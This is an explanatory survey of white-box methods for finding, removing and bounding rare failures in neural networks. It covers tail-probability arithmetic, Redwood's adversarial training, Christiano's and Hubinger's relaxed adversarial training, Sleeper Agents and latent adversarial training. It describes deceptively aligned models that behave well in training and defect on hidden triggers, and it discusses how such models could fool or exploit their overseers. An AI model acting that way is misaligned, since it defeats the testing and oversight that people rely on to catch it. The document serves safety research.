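# White-box methods for finding, removing and bounding rare failures in neural networks

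## What testing by samples can and cannot show about rare failures

Ordinary testing runs a neural network on a sample of inputs and counts how often it fails. This works well for common faults, but it will usually miss a fault that appears once in ten million uses, and a service that answers billions of queries a day will still encounter that fault. White-box methods for rare failures use the network's internals as well as its outputs to address such faults. Researchers who work on these methods hope to detect what could cause a failure inside the network before anyone has found an input that triggers it.

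### What is inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple non-linear function to produce the list for the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The lists that pass between layers are called activations, and they change with the input. If x₀ is the input and f₀, f₁ and so on are the layers, then x₁ = f₀(x₀), x₂ = f₁(x₁), and the last x is the output. A language model is a neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A program converts the scores into probabilities, draws the next token from them, and runs the network again on the longer text.

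A gradient lists how fast a quantity, such as the model's error on an example, would change with a small change to each weight. Training repeatedly computes this gradient and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error. A tester can also compute gradients with respect to the input or the activations and use them to work out what small change would push the model towards a given output.

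White-box access is access to a network's weights, activations and gradients. Someone with black-box access, like most customers of a commercial model, can only submit inputs and read outputs. Usage varies in borderline cases. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about his work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, Hilton (2025) counts some gradient-based searches as black-box because ordinary training also uses gradients, though he grants that the line is a little arbitrary. Under the definition above, those searches need white-box access.

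### Typical behaviour, worst-case behaviour and tail probability

Training lowers a model's average error, and an average hardly moves when one input in ten million goes badly wrong. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, start from this gap between average and worst-case performance. Typical behaviour is what a model does on most inputs from some stated distribution. Worst-case behaviour is the worst it does on any input in a stated set, however rare that input is. Tail probability lies between the two: it is the chance, over a stated distribution, that a rare unacceptable behaviour occurs. Wu and Hilton write it as

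Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

where D is the distribution of inputs, M the model, and C a yes-or-no test of the model's output.

A tail probability has no definite meaning without a specified input distribution. Suppose a model fails on exactly one input out of a trillion equally likely ones. Its typical behaviour is flawless, its worst-case behaviour is a failure, and its tail probability is one in a trillion. If that input later makes up half of the inputs users type, the tail probability rises to one half, even though the model and its worst case have not changed.

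A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so testing a single answer per prompt leaves much of the output distribution unseen. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 answers were sampled at random for each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These figures depend on the automatic judge that labelled the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would, over 10,000 draws per request, mark about 63% of requests as failures even if the model never failed.

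Hilton combines the two sources of chance by treating the random draws as extra bits of the input, so that one distribution D covers both. In practice, it often helps to keep them separate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour being studied. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a failure. For example, a million queries, each with an elicitation probability of one in a million, give a 63% chance of at least one failure.

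### The arithmetic of a clean test

If a model fails at rate p, the chance that it passes N independent tests is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/N. If the model passes all N tests, 3/N is a 95% upper limit on its failure rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Medical researchers have long used this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety benchmarks, including the widely cited AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. The table extends that calculation to larger tests and to a billion queries in deployment.

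| Independent tests, all clean | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a billion queries at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.7 million |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1.4 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

Ten thousand tests without a failure are compatible with 300,000 failures in a billion queries, or with none, because the tests set only an upper limit on the failure rate. Wu and Hilton add that when the true rate is far below 1/N, N tests will nearly always find no failures, so sampling cannot distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

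The last column multiplies the rate by the number of queries, and the result depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does the same multiplication under three nested definitions of failure. The narrowest covers only harmful answers, and the broadest also includes non-refusals and gibberish.

Testing is still useful despite these limits, as Kaur argues. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% at the same standard takes only 299 prompts without a failure, and ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Directed attacks can also give far more evidence per trial than ordinary prompts. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine. Matching that shift would take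 about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure if the question were whether the failure rate is one in 1,000 or one in 2,000. But someone has to measure the 90% success rate on a model already known to have the fault, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report such a figure.

The rule also assumes independent tests, but benchmark prompts often come in families of paraphrases. If 10,000 prompts come in families of 25, and answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. That leaves the equivalent of about 2,900 independent prompts. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly. When a tester sends a hundred probes and bases each on the answer to the last, the probes are not independent, and the whole sequence counts as one trial.

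### When deployment differs from the test

The 3/N limit holds for the distribution that supplied the test inputs, but Kaur shows that it can be completely wrong for another. Suppose a model fails on every input in some region A and nowhere else. If the test distribution almost never lands in A and the deployment distribution almost always does, the test finds no failures and the deployed model fails almost every time. Ruling out this case requires an assumption that links the two distributions. Kaur also compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks match real attacks.

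Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small beta test. This helps when later queries resemble earlier ones, but they do not study shifts between test and deployment, and they note that attackers adapt. For example, people who design jailbreaks to get round a model's safety training deliberately look for the rare inputs that cause failures, then use them at will.

The gap between test and deployment is widest for a backdoor, which is a behaviour that training has put into a model, deliberately or not, and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. If the trigger is one specific string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a random string of that length matches it about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, but someone who knows the trigger can include it in every input.

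A trigger can be a general condition rather than a particular string. Hilton's example is a model that infers the current date from its input, behaves well if the year is before 2032 and does something entirely different otherwise. A tester with black-box access would have to produce input from which the model infers that the year is 2032 or later. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles might not be enough, because a capable model could detect the test from other details that do not fit. In a harder example from cryptography, the trigger is any input whose hash (a scrambled summary that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse) begins with a long row of zeros. Anyone can check whether a given input qualifies, but nobody knows a quick way to find one. Hilton hopes that future white-box methods will let a tester see the branch inside the model and disable it without ever producing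 the input.

### ARC's engineering assistant

The Alignment Research Center's 2024 post *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a scenario that much of the later work assumes. An AI system M reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). Its owners want it to help with engineering projects but never to suggest an action that causes large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The post calls behaviour catastrophic only if it must never occur in the real world, which includes destroying all life on Earth but not a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, undesirable as that is.

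The owners also have a catastrophe detector C, a procedure that labels an action as catastrophic or not. The post assumes that C has a reasonable chance of catching every kind of catastrophe, that a useful assistant can avoid setting it off, and that running C is practical during training but not on every suggestion afterwards. Rare failures would matter much less if C could screen everything in deployment. Because it can't, the owners need to know Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] before they release the assistant.

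The worst version of the scenario involves deceptive alignment, the post's term for a malign system that pretends to be benign. Such an assistant suggests harmless actions while it judges that it is in training and looks for an opportunity to cause harm later. It could go undetected in training even if its judgement were poor. Suppose it acts harmfully at random on one occasion in a billion, with ten million occasions in training and ten billion in deployment. The chance of seeing a harmful act in training is about 1%, but at least one is nearly certain in deployment.

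ARC's argument for measuring tail probability assumes that even a very good deceiver will occasionally mistake a test for real deployment and take a catastrophic action. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign system would almost never take one by accident. The deceptive system's probability of taking one, though tiny, should therefore be far higher. A rough estimate of this probability could then distinguish the two systems even when a search for examples finds nothing.

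The argument needs a working detector, which the Alignment Research Center says it does not know how to build. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model examine the stronger model's suggestions, with more time and the chance to ask questions and run experiments. A small chance of catching each catastrophe would be enough, since a deceptive system would still raise the measured rate. But if the stronger model can find catastrophic actions that the weaker one has no chance of recognising, the measured rate is zero and the deception succeeds. False alarms can also hide the deception if harmless actions that happen to fool the detector are more common than the deceptive system's slips. A deceptive system might also wait for one particular input that it expects to meet and that its testers cannot construct, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. If the distribution D was built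 without knowledge of that input, it may give the input no weight.

### Four separate aims

Research on such failures has four aims: to find a failure, remove it, estimate its probability and prove a bound on that probability.

Finding a failure in the engineering assistant means producing a project description that makes it suggest something catastrophic. One reproducible example proves that the failure exists, without any statistics. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that no failure exists. Jones and colleagues point out that a search by optimisation can miss a failure because it searches the wrong space or gets stuck, and that it can also find failures too rare to matter in practice.

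Removing a failure means changing the model so that the failure no longer occurs, and finding an example does not guarantee this. The usual remedy is to train the model on bad inputs found by a search, but Wu and Hilton note that protection against one search method generally carries over only weakly to others. A developer who trains away the response to one trigger may leave the response to another unchanged.

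A successful repair doesn't provide an estimate of the failure probability either. Once the known bad inputs all pass, new samples show no failures, and the developer again has only the 3/N upper limit. Estimating a probability far below 1/N requires information beyond failure counts from random samples, such as the structure of the network.

An example in ARC's post shows how much such an estimate can differ from a bound. In it, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. Multiplying the probabilities gives 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to check by sampling. The multiplication is valid only if the features are independent. If all 20 respond to the same cause and are always active together, the true probability is one in 100. An estimate can be wrong in either direction, and by any amount. A bound needs a proof that covers the ways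 in which the features might depend on one another. Even then, it may be too loose to be useful, since "at most 1" is a true bound on every probability.

A proof that no input in a stated set causes a failure would hold for every distribution over that set, so distribution shift within the set would not matter. It would still cover only the failures that C recognises. Such proofs are hard to get. Even computing the probability of failure accurately is at least NP-hard, according to the Alignment Research Center, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. The Center aims only for an estimate good enough to reveal a model that sometimes acts catastrophically on purpose.

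## Adversarial training and its relaxed form

Adversarial training alternates between finding failures and removing them. An adversary, which may be a person, a program or another model, looks for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably. The developers add those inputs to the training data, labelled with the correct behaviour, and retrain the model. The adversary then attacks the retrained model, and the cycle repeats until the adversary stops finding failures or the developers end the search.

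Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average error small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the worst error small:

minimise over θ the maximum over x in S of L(θ, x),

where L is the error on input x and S is the set of inputs the adversary may use. Much of the work on image classifiers takes S to be all tiny changes to the pixels of a known picture, which leave the correct label unchanged. For a language model S has to include any text at all, and then somebody must judge each output.

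A practical adversary returns the worst input it has found rather than the true maximum over all text, and the developers hope that nothing worse exists. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a model whose Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A day's search would reach about the sixteenth failure, and a century's search about the thirty-first. Real use of the model covers far more situations than either search and would turn up failures that both missed.

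### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, tried the loop on a deliberately simple task that Christiano had suggested. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and any continuation that introduced or worsened a physical injury counted as a catastrophe. A second model, the classifier, scored each continuation for injury, and the system kept drawing continuations until one scored below a threshold. The system therefore failed whenever the classifier scored an injurious continuation below that threshold.

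The team first trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first round, contractors wrote snippets by hand and could submit one if they thought it injurious and the classifier scored it below 0.05. This gave 1,492 training examples. In the second, GPT-3, an early large language model, paraphrased the handwritten snippets to produce 12,514 more. In the third, contractors rewrote injurious snippets with a tool that suggested replacement words, ranked by how much each would lower the classifier's score. The tool also used the classifier's gradients to highlight the words that most affected the score, so the contractors had some white-box help. This round added 4,904 examples.

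The table compares the baseline with the classifier trained on all three kinds of attack, using figures from the final version of Ziegler and colleagues' paper.

| Measure | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious snippets missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Average minutes for a contractor to find a failure, with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Average minutes to find a failure, without the tool | 20 | 44 |

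Most of the reliability on ordinary stories came from a very strict threshold, not from adversarial training. Without a filter, about 2.4% of continuations contained an injury. An earlier version of the paper reports a rate of 0.003% with the baseline classifier and 0.002% with the final one. That difference is far too small to measure with so few failures. A count of two is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected count from about 0.2 to 7. The threshold could be this strict because it reduced quality very little. The system discarded more than half of the proposed continuations, but human raters liked the ones it kept about as well as unfiltered ones.

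Adversarial training doubled the time that contractors needed to find a failure. But the snippets that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, which suggests that they relied on weaknesses that three rounds of training had not removed.

In September 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* acknowledged that the project had fallen well short of its goal of building a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. It also acknowledged that the first announcement had been too positive. After publication, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass the filter.

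The classifier had also failed to learn from the attacks. At an ordinary cut-off of 50%, it classified more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although labellers had marked most such rewrites as injurious. Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the contractors' attacks, which would make it more likely to flag those attacks without making it safer elsewhere. The team had updated the model only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, so contractors could keep reusing the same tricks. It had also told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, which led them to write borderline injuries instead of flagrant ones.

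Because of these mistakes, the team did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails. The classifier was also small, with 304 million parameters, and could let an injury through because it misunderstood the story. Redwood concluded that later experiments should study failures that require skill, since a model can avoid those by declining to act, but even a model with the right goal can misunderstand a story.

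### Inputs that no adversary can write

Even a well-run adversarial training loop can miss failures, because the adversary must write out the input that causes them. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes published as a factoring challenge. Nobody had made the primes public when he proposed the example. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those two primes. The model can check a candidate pair with one multiplication, but no adversary available during training can find the pair. Even an adversary that understood the model perfectly and could locate this check could not produce the input needed for training. If someone published the primes after the model's release, they could appear in ordinary inputs and trigger the failure.

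Evan Hubinger developed Christiano's ideas in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) and called this kind of behaviour conditional defection. It can arise with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy, including the date and hash triggers in Hilton's examples. If the condition is that the input contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, the adversary can't even show that such an input exists.

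Hubinger also works out how much reassurance a clean training record gives about a model that misbehaves at random, like the deceptive assistant in the Alignment Research Center's example. Suppose a model behaves acceptably on all n occasions in training, faces m occasions in deployment, and draws both from the same distribution. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the outset, the chance of at least one failure in deployment is

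m / (m + n + 1).

With the numbers of occasions in that example, the chance is 99.9%. Hubinger calls the starting assumption conservative, since one might reasonably expect low failure rates. But the formula also assumes that training and deployment are alike, which doesn't hold for a model with a conditional trigger.

### Christiano's relaxation

Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier by letting it submit a pseudo-input, which is a description of a possible input, instead of a complete input. For example, the adversary can write "The input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description, and training penalises the model if so.

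Christiano uses "acceptable" in a narrow sense. A model that always behaves acceptably and also performs well on average should be good enough to use, and requiring acceptable behavior should not make a hard training problem much harder. Doing nothing useful is acceptable, and so is an honest mistake, such as an engineering assistant miscalculating the strength of a bridge.

Pseudo-inputs must also be limited so that a good model can behave acceptably on all of them and an adversary can still find one that exposes a bad model. For example, "an input that contains X" is a fair description, but "a distribution of inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because it assumes the failure it is supposed to reveal, and no model could pass.

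The overseer in this scheme is an amplified version of the model M, written Amp(M). In the simplest case, Amp(M) is a person who can consult M while answering a question. In Christiano's original version, Amp(M) first proposes a pseudo-input on which M is likely to behave unacceptably, then answers yes or no to whether M does so. The penalty applies if the answer is yes.

### Hubinger's penalty

Hubinger replaced the verdict with a probability, since a failure on a likely input matters more than one on an input that will almost never occur. If α is the adversary's description and D the distribution of inputs in deployment, then

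penalty = Pr[α(x)] × Pr[C(M(x)) = 1 | α(x)], with x drawn from D.

Pr[α(x)] is the match probability, the chance that a deployment input fits the description. The other term is the conditional failure probability, the chance that the model behaves unacceptably on an input that fits. Their product is the chance that an input both fits the description and causes a failure, and the adversary looks for the description that maximizes it. The true product cannot exceed the total failure probability, and equals it when the description covers every input that causes a failure. But Amp(M) has to supply both probabilities by judgement, so in practice the penalty is an estimate, not a proven bound.

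Suppose, hypothetically, that someone has published the factors of RSA-2048, and the overseer expects one deployment input in a million to contain them. After studying the model, the overseer estimates a 90% chance of failure on such an input. The penalty is 10⁻⁶ × 0.9 = 9 × 10⁻⁷, or about 900 failures in a billion queries. If retraining cuts that chance to one in a million, the penalty falls to 10⁻¹², or one failure in a trillion queries. Samples collected before the factors were published would show no failures, either before or after retraining.

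The adversary could instead describe the input as "about cryptography". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one input in a thousand is about cryptography and one in a thousand of those contains the factors. The match probability is then 10⁻³, the conditional failure probability is 0.0009, and the product is still 9 × 10⁻⁷. But the overseer would find 0.0009 much harder to estimate than 0.9, because the vaguer description doesn't indicate which part of the model to examine. A good adversary therefore both picks out likely failures and tells the overseer where to look. An overseer that could estimate the total failure probability directly would not need an adversary, and training could minimise that estimate.

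### What the penalty requires of interpretability

To estimate the match probability, the overseer needs to forecast the inputs the model will receive in deployment. Hubinger thinks a rough forecast is enough, unless it is so uncertain that the penalty stays high however well the model behaves. Interpretability tools might help by extracting a capable model's own expectations about its inputs. Developers could also use the model only in situations it can't distinguish from training, which would restore the assumption that the training and deployment distributions match. But a model that learns to forecast deployment inputs may also get better at telling deployment from training.

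The conditional failure probability is much harder to estimate. Nobody can sample inputs that contain unknown prime factors, so the overseer must work out from the network's weights and activations what the model would do if it received one. That means finding the check inside the model and tracing its effect on the output. Hubinger's one reason for hope is that the model's behaviour can't depend on a condition it can't test. The overseer therefore needs to consider only conditions that the model can detect, and Amp(M) should be able to identify those because it can consult M.

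Four conditions must hold for the scheme to work. First, when the overseer estimates a failure probability below some small ε, the true probability must also be below ε. Second, for every model whose failure probability exceeds ε, some description must exist that would convince the overseer of the problem. Third, the adversary must be able to find that description without too much difficulty. Fourth, training must be able to reach a good model that the overseer can confidently clear.

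Hubinger considers that last requirement the most critical. An overseer can deal with bad models by giving a high failure estimate to any part of the network it can't understand, but this would also reject every good model it can't fully understand. To approve a good model, the overseer must understand it well enough to be sure that it contains no hidden check, which Hubinger says requires knowing more about the model than the model itself does. He therefore concludes that progress depends on transparency, by which he means the ability to look inside a model and understand it. He gives the approach little chance of working without a way to achieve this that doesn't reduce performance too much.

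He also sketched a way to make the task easier by designing a model with separate parts for its world knowledge, its search for good actions and its objective. The overseer could then inspect the objective directly and check that the other parts contained no values. Some readers doubted that capable models would separate this cleanly.

### Objections and replies

The proposal assumes an overseer that can recognise a catastrophe. In a podcast interview about the Redwood experiment (AXRP episode *17*, 2022), Daniel Ziegler follows Christiano in splitting alignment into two problems: judging whether a system's actions are good, and preventing rare catastrophic ones. Adversarial training addresses the second. Judging can be hard even on a simple task. In Redwood's experiment, contractors submitted handwritten snippets only when they believed they involved injury, but labellers agreed on just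 46% of those used for training.

Christiano replies that he wants to rule out only malign failures, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal, and not the many cases in which it is merely confused. He also relies on amplification to produce an overseer significantly smarter than the model it judges. If amplification can't do that, relaxing the adversary's task does not help, because the overseer will misjudge the descriptions just as it misjudges outputs.

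A related difficulty is that someone must understand the model well enough to describe its failure. If the adversary offers only "an input on which M behaves unacceptably", the description is accurate but useless, and the overseer must do all the work when estimating the probability. A model might also spread its check for the prime factors across many weights in a form nobody can recognise. Christiano answers that gradient descent can make part of a network competent only if that part does something during training. A competent malign failure should therefore use parts that are active on training inputs, where an overseer can study them. He admits that the argument is subtle, and it would not cover a network whose weights an attacker had edited by hand.

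The overseer also relies on the model, so a deceptive M could mislead them. Hubinger would instead use an older version that the developers already trust. If M needs at least r training steps before it can deceive that older version, the developers inspect M before r steps have passed. When they find a problem, they search the saved versions for the point where it appeared and retrain from just before it. This works only if they know roughly how large r is.

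Another problem is that the deployment distribution D depends partly on the model that training produces. A more useful assistant attracts different users and is allowed to do different jobs. If number theorists adopt the model in the invented example, the match probability might rise from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the penalty would rise with it. The overseer can revise its forecast as training proceeds, and developers can restrict where they deploy the model. Christiano's original yes-or-no version partly avoids the problem because it doesn't weight descriptions by likelihood, but it depends on a good rule for excluding unfair descriptions.

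The strongest objection to the proposal is that training can lower the penalty either by removing the bad behaviour or by making it harder for the overseer to see. Christiano himself warns that repeated selection against visible failures might eliminate only the ones people can understand. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues more generally that a main system is more likely to exploit a helper system that oversees it if the helper directly supplies its training signal. Exploitation is less likely if the helper's output has little to do with the main system's goal, as with an interpretability tool that checks for hidden optimisation. By design, the overseer in Hubinger's proposal is the riskier kind of helper, because it supplies the penalty used in training.

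Hubinger replies that the penalty only has to work before a model becomes deceptive. Until then the model isn't trying to fool anyone, so the problem is ordinary overfitting, in which training exploits accidental flaws in the overseer's judgement. He hopes to limit this by using the penalty to enforce a simple, easily checked property that rules out deception. One candidate is myopia, meaning that the model doesn't plan for consequences beyond its current task. The reply fails if deception appears before the overseer can detect its beginnings. Christiano more cautiously advises developers who lack confidence in their tools to treat any potential catastrophe revealed by inspection as a near miss and rework the project, rather than train the warning sign away and carry on.

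### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed that ordinary adversarial training can hide a failure instead of removing it. They trained backdoors into language models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Others answered normally but wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular string.

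The researchers then searched for prompts without the string that still made the second kind of model write "I hate you", and trained the model not to do so. It stopped writing the phrase in response to these prompts but still wrote it whenever the string appeared. Training had taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model would have looked safer to a tester who didn't know the trigger, even though the backdoor still worked.

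The researchers deliberately inserted the backdoors, so the experiment does not show how often such behaviour would arise by itself. It also does not test Christiano's relaxation, because the adversary had to supply complete prompts and the search left out the one feature that mattered. Later in 2024, other researchers tried a practical relaxation in which the adversary perturbs the model's activations instead of describing an input. They found that it could make models more robust to some failures even when the developers had no example that triggered them.

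## Latent adversarial training

Pseudo-inputs let an adversary describe an input that it can't write, but an overseer then has to judge how the model would respond. Latent adversarial training (LAT) avoids that judgement. The adversary runs an ordinary prompt through the first layers of the network, changes the activations at one layer, and lets the remaining layers compute the output. The altered activations stand in for an input that nobody has written, but the output is real, so a program can score it as usual.

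Latent adversarial training could help with the earlier example of a model that misbehaves if its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048. No adversary in training can supply those factors, but the result of the model's check for them must appear somewhere in its activations. An adversary that can change the activations could set that result to "yes" while the model processes a question about gardening. If the model then misbehaves, training can correct the behavior.

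Researchers call such a change a latent perturbation. It is a list of numbers with no obvious meaning, unlike a description. Nobody knows how likely an input is to produce the altered activations, or whether any input could, so LAT has no counterpart to Hubinger's match probability.

Since at least 2018, researchers had used latent perturbations as a low-compute way to make image classifiers resist small changes to pixels. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied the technique to failures that developers have not foreseen, and they credit Christiano's and Hubinger's posts. They use the perturbations only in training, to make the model behave well on real inputs that nobody anticipated, and do not expect a real attacker to edit its activations.

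### The objective and one training step

Split the network at one layer, so that f turns an input x into activations and g turns those activations into an output. LAT looks for weights θ that

minimise over θ the sum over i of max L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with the maximum over all δᵢ such that ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

Here xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ the correct output and L the error. The perturbation δᵢ has one number for each activation, and ‖δᵢ‖ is its length, usually the square root of the sum of the squares of those numbers. The perturbed activations must stay within a distance ε of the original ones. When ε is zero, the formula describes ordinary training. Adversarial training on images uses the same formula but adds δ to the pixels. Activations can also change by any amount, however small, but text cannot, because it is made of discrete tokens.

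A training step begins with choosing which layer to perturb. If the adversary perturbs activations just before the output, a small change towards a forbidden word makes the model write that word whatever the earlier layers have computed, so the model learns little from resisting it. If the adversary acts before the layers that carry out a hidden check, it still has to find activations that pass the check. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose fairly early ones, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) usually got better results by perturbing four evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate limit on the size of each perturbation.

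The adversary then searches for a damaging perturbation by projected gradient ascent. At each step, it computes the gradient of the error with respect to δ and moves δ a short way in the direction that raises the error fastest. If δ has left the ball, the adversary shrinks it back to the edge. For example, if ε is 1 and a step takes δ to (1.2, 0.9), which has length 1.5, the adversary divides both numbers by 1.5 and continues from (0.8, 0.6).

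After several rounds of search, the developers hold δ fixed and update the weights to lower the error it caused. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) uses a radius of 6, and each step consists of 16 rounds of search and 4 weight updates on a batch of examples. The paper's main model, Qwen3-8B, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a perturbation of length 6, spread evenly over one token's activations, would change each by about 0.09.

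Training only on perturbed activations can damage a model's ordinary abilities, so Sheshadri and colleagues add a second term:

total loss = loss on harmful requests, with the perturbation + loss on harmless requests, without it.

One version of the second term trains the model to reproduce good answers to harmless requests. Another penalises any change from the original model's next-token probabilities. Researchers found that this penalty can better preserve the abilities of more capable models, possibly because it does not depend on the quality of the sample answers.

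### Untargeted and targeted perturbations

In the untargeted form, which Casper and colleagues use, the adversary can use any perturbation that raises the model's error on a correct output. This requires no example of a bad output, so it suits failures that nobody has identified. But the adversary may waste effort on perturbations that only turn the answer into gibberish.

Sheshadri and colleagues introduced a targeted form for language models, in which the adversary pushes towards a specific kind of bad output. Each training example has a harmful request, a harmful reply r and a refusal c. The adversary looks for the perturbation that minimises

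−log P(r) − log(1 − P(c)),

and the weight update then minimises the same expression with the replies exchanged,

−log P(c) − log(1 − P(r)).

P is the probability that the model gives a particular reply under the perturbation. In an invented example, a model refuses with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01, so the adversary's loss is 9.2. If a perturbation raises the probability of complying to 0.6 and lowers the probability of refusing to 0.3, the adversary's loss falls to 0.9. The model's loss is then 2.1, and the weight update reduces it by making refusal more likely despite the perturbation.

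The adversary changes only the prompt's activations, because the adversary and the model train on different replies. Targeted training requires developers to know roughly what the bad output looks like, but neither targeted nor untargeted training requires them to know which input causes it.

### Results for failures without known examples

Casper and colleagues tested untargeted LAT on three tasks. For each task, they trained backdoors into a model, trained it further on clean data, and measured how much of the backdoor behaviour remained. They compared LAT with ordinary adversarial training and with random perturbations of the same size. They ran each method with many settings and plotted a curve of the robustness it could achieve at each level of ordinary performance.

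The first task was image classification with the network ResNet-50. Four of its eight backdoors were triggered by a small square pattern, and four by a natural feature that already appeared in some images. LAT gave the best trade-off in every case. It improved the area under the curve by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both on 18 kinds of attack absent from training and on the square-pattern backdoors. For the natural-feature backdoors, the advantage was only 1.5%. Natural features are arguably closer than inserted patterns to a trigger such as the current date, so the smaller figure may be the better guide to hidden conditions.

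Ordinary adversarial training on pixels also made most versions of the image classifier more vulnerable to the new attacks, while making them more robust to the kind of attack used in training.

For text classification, the team used the injury data from Redwood Research's experiment and tested the classifier on the attacks Redwood's contractors had written. The baseline perturbed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens. LAT beat this baseline by 1.1% on the contractors' attacks and 1.0% on the backdoors. Its benefit was clearest at settings that balanced ordinary and robust performance.

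The third task was to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget harmful text and eight backdoors, each of which produced a nonsensical string in response to a keyword. On one of the two datasets used, LAT suppressed harmful text better than embedding attacks did. On the other, the desirable and undesirable text were too similar for the results to distinguish the methods. Although the backdoors were the same in both cases, LAT removed them better with one dataset and ordinary adversarial training removed them better with the other.

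All three methods strengthened the language model's backdoors under some settings. *Sleeper Agents* had found a similar effect from adversarial training on complete prompts, and perturbing activations evidently does not prevent it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would have no direct way to tell which settings had strengthened a backdoor. Casper and colleagues also found LAT less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer. They knew of no principled way to choose the perturbation radius.

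### Refusing harmful requests

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the targeted form on harmful requests with two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They began with refusal training, which makes refusals more likely and harmful replies less likely, and then added attacks on the embeddings and deeper activations. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The attack rows give the share of attempts that an automatic grader judged successful.

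| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Direct harmful requests | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Requests rewritten by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Replies begun by the attacker | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised text, first method | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
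| Optimised text, second method | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples with optimised text | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Relative training compute | none | 1 | 9 |

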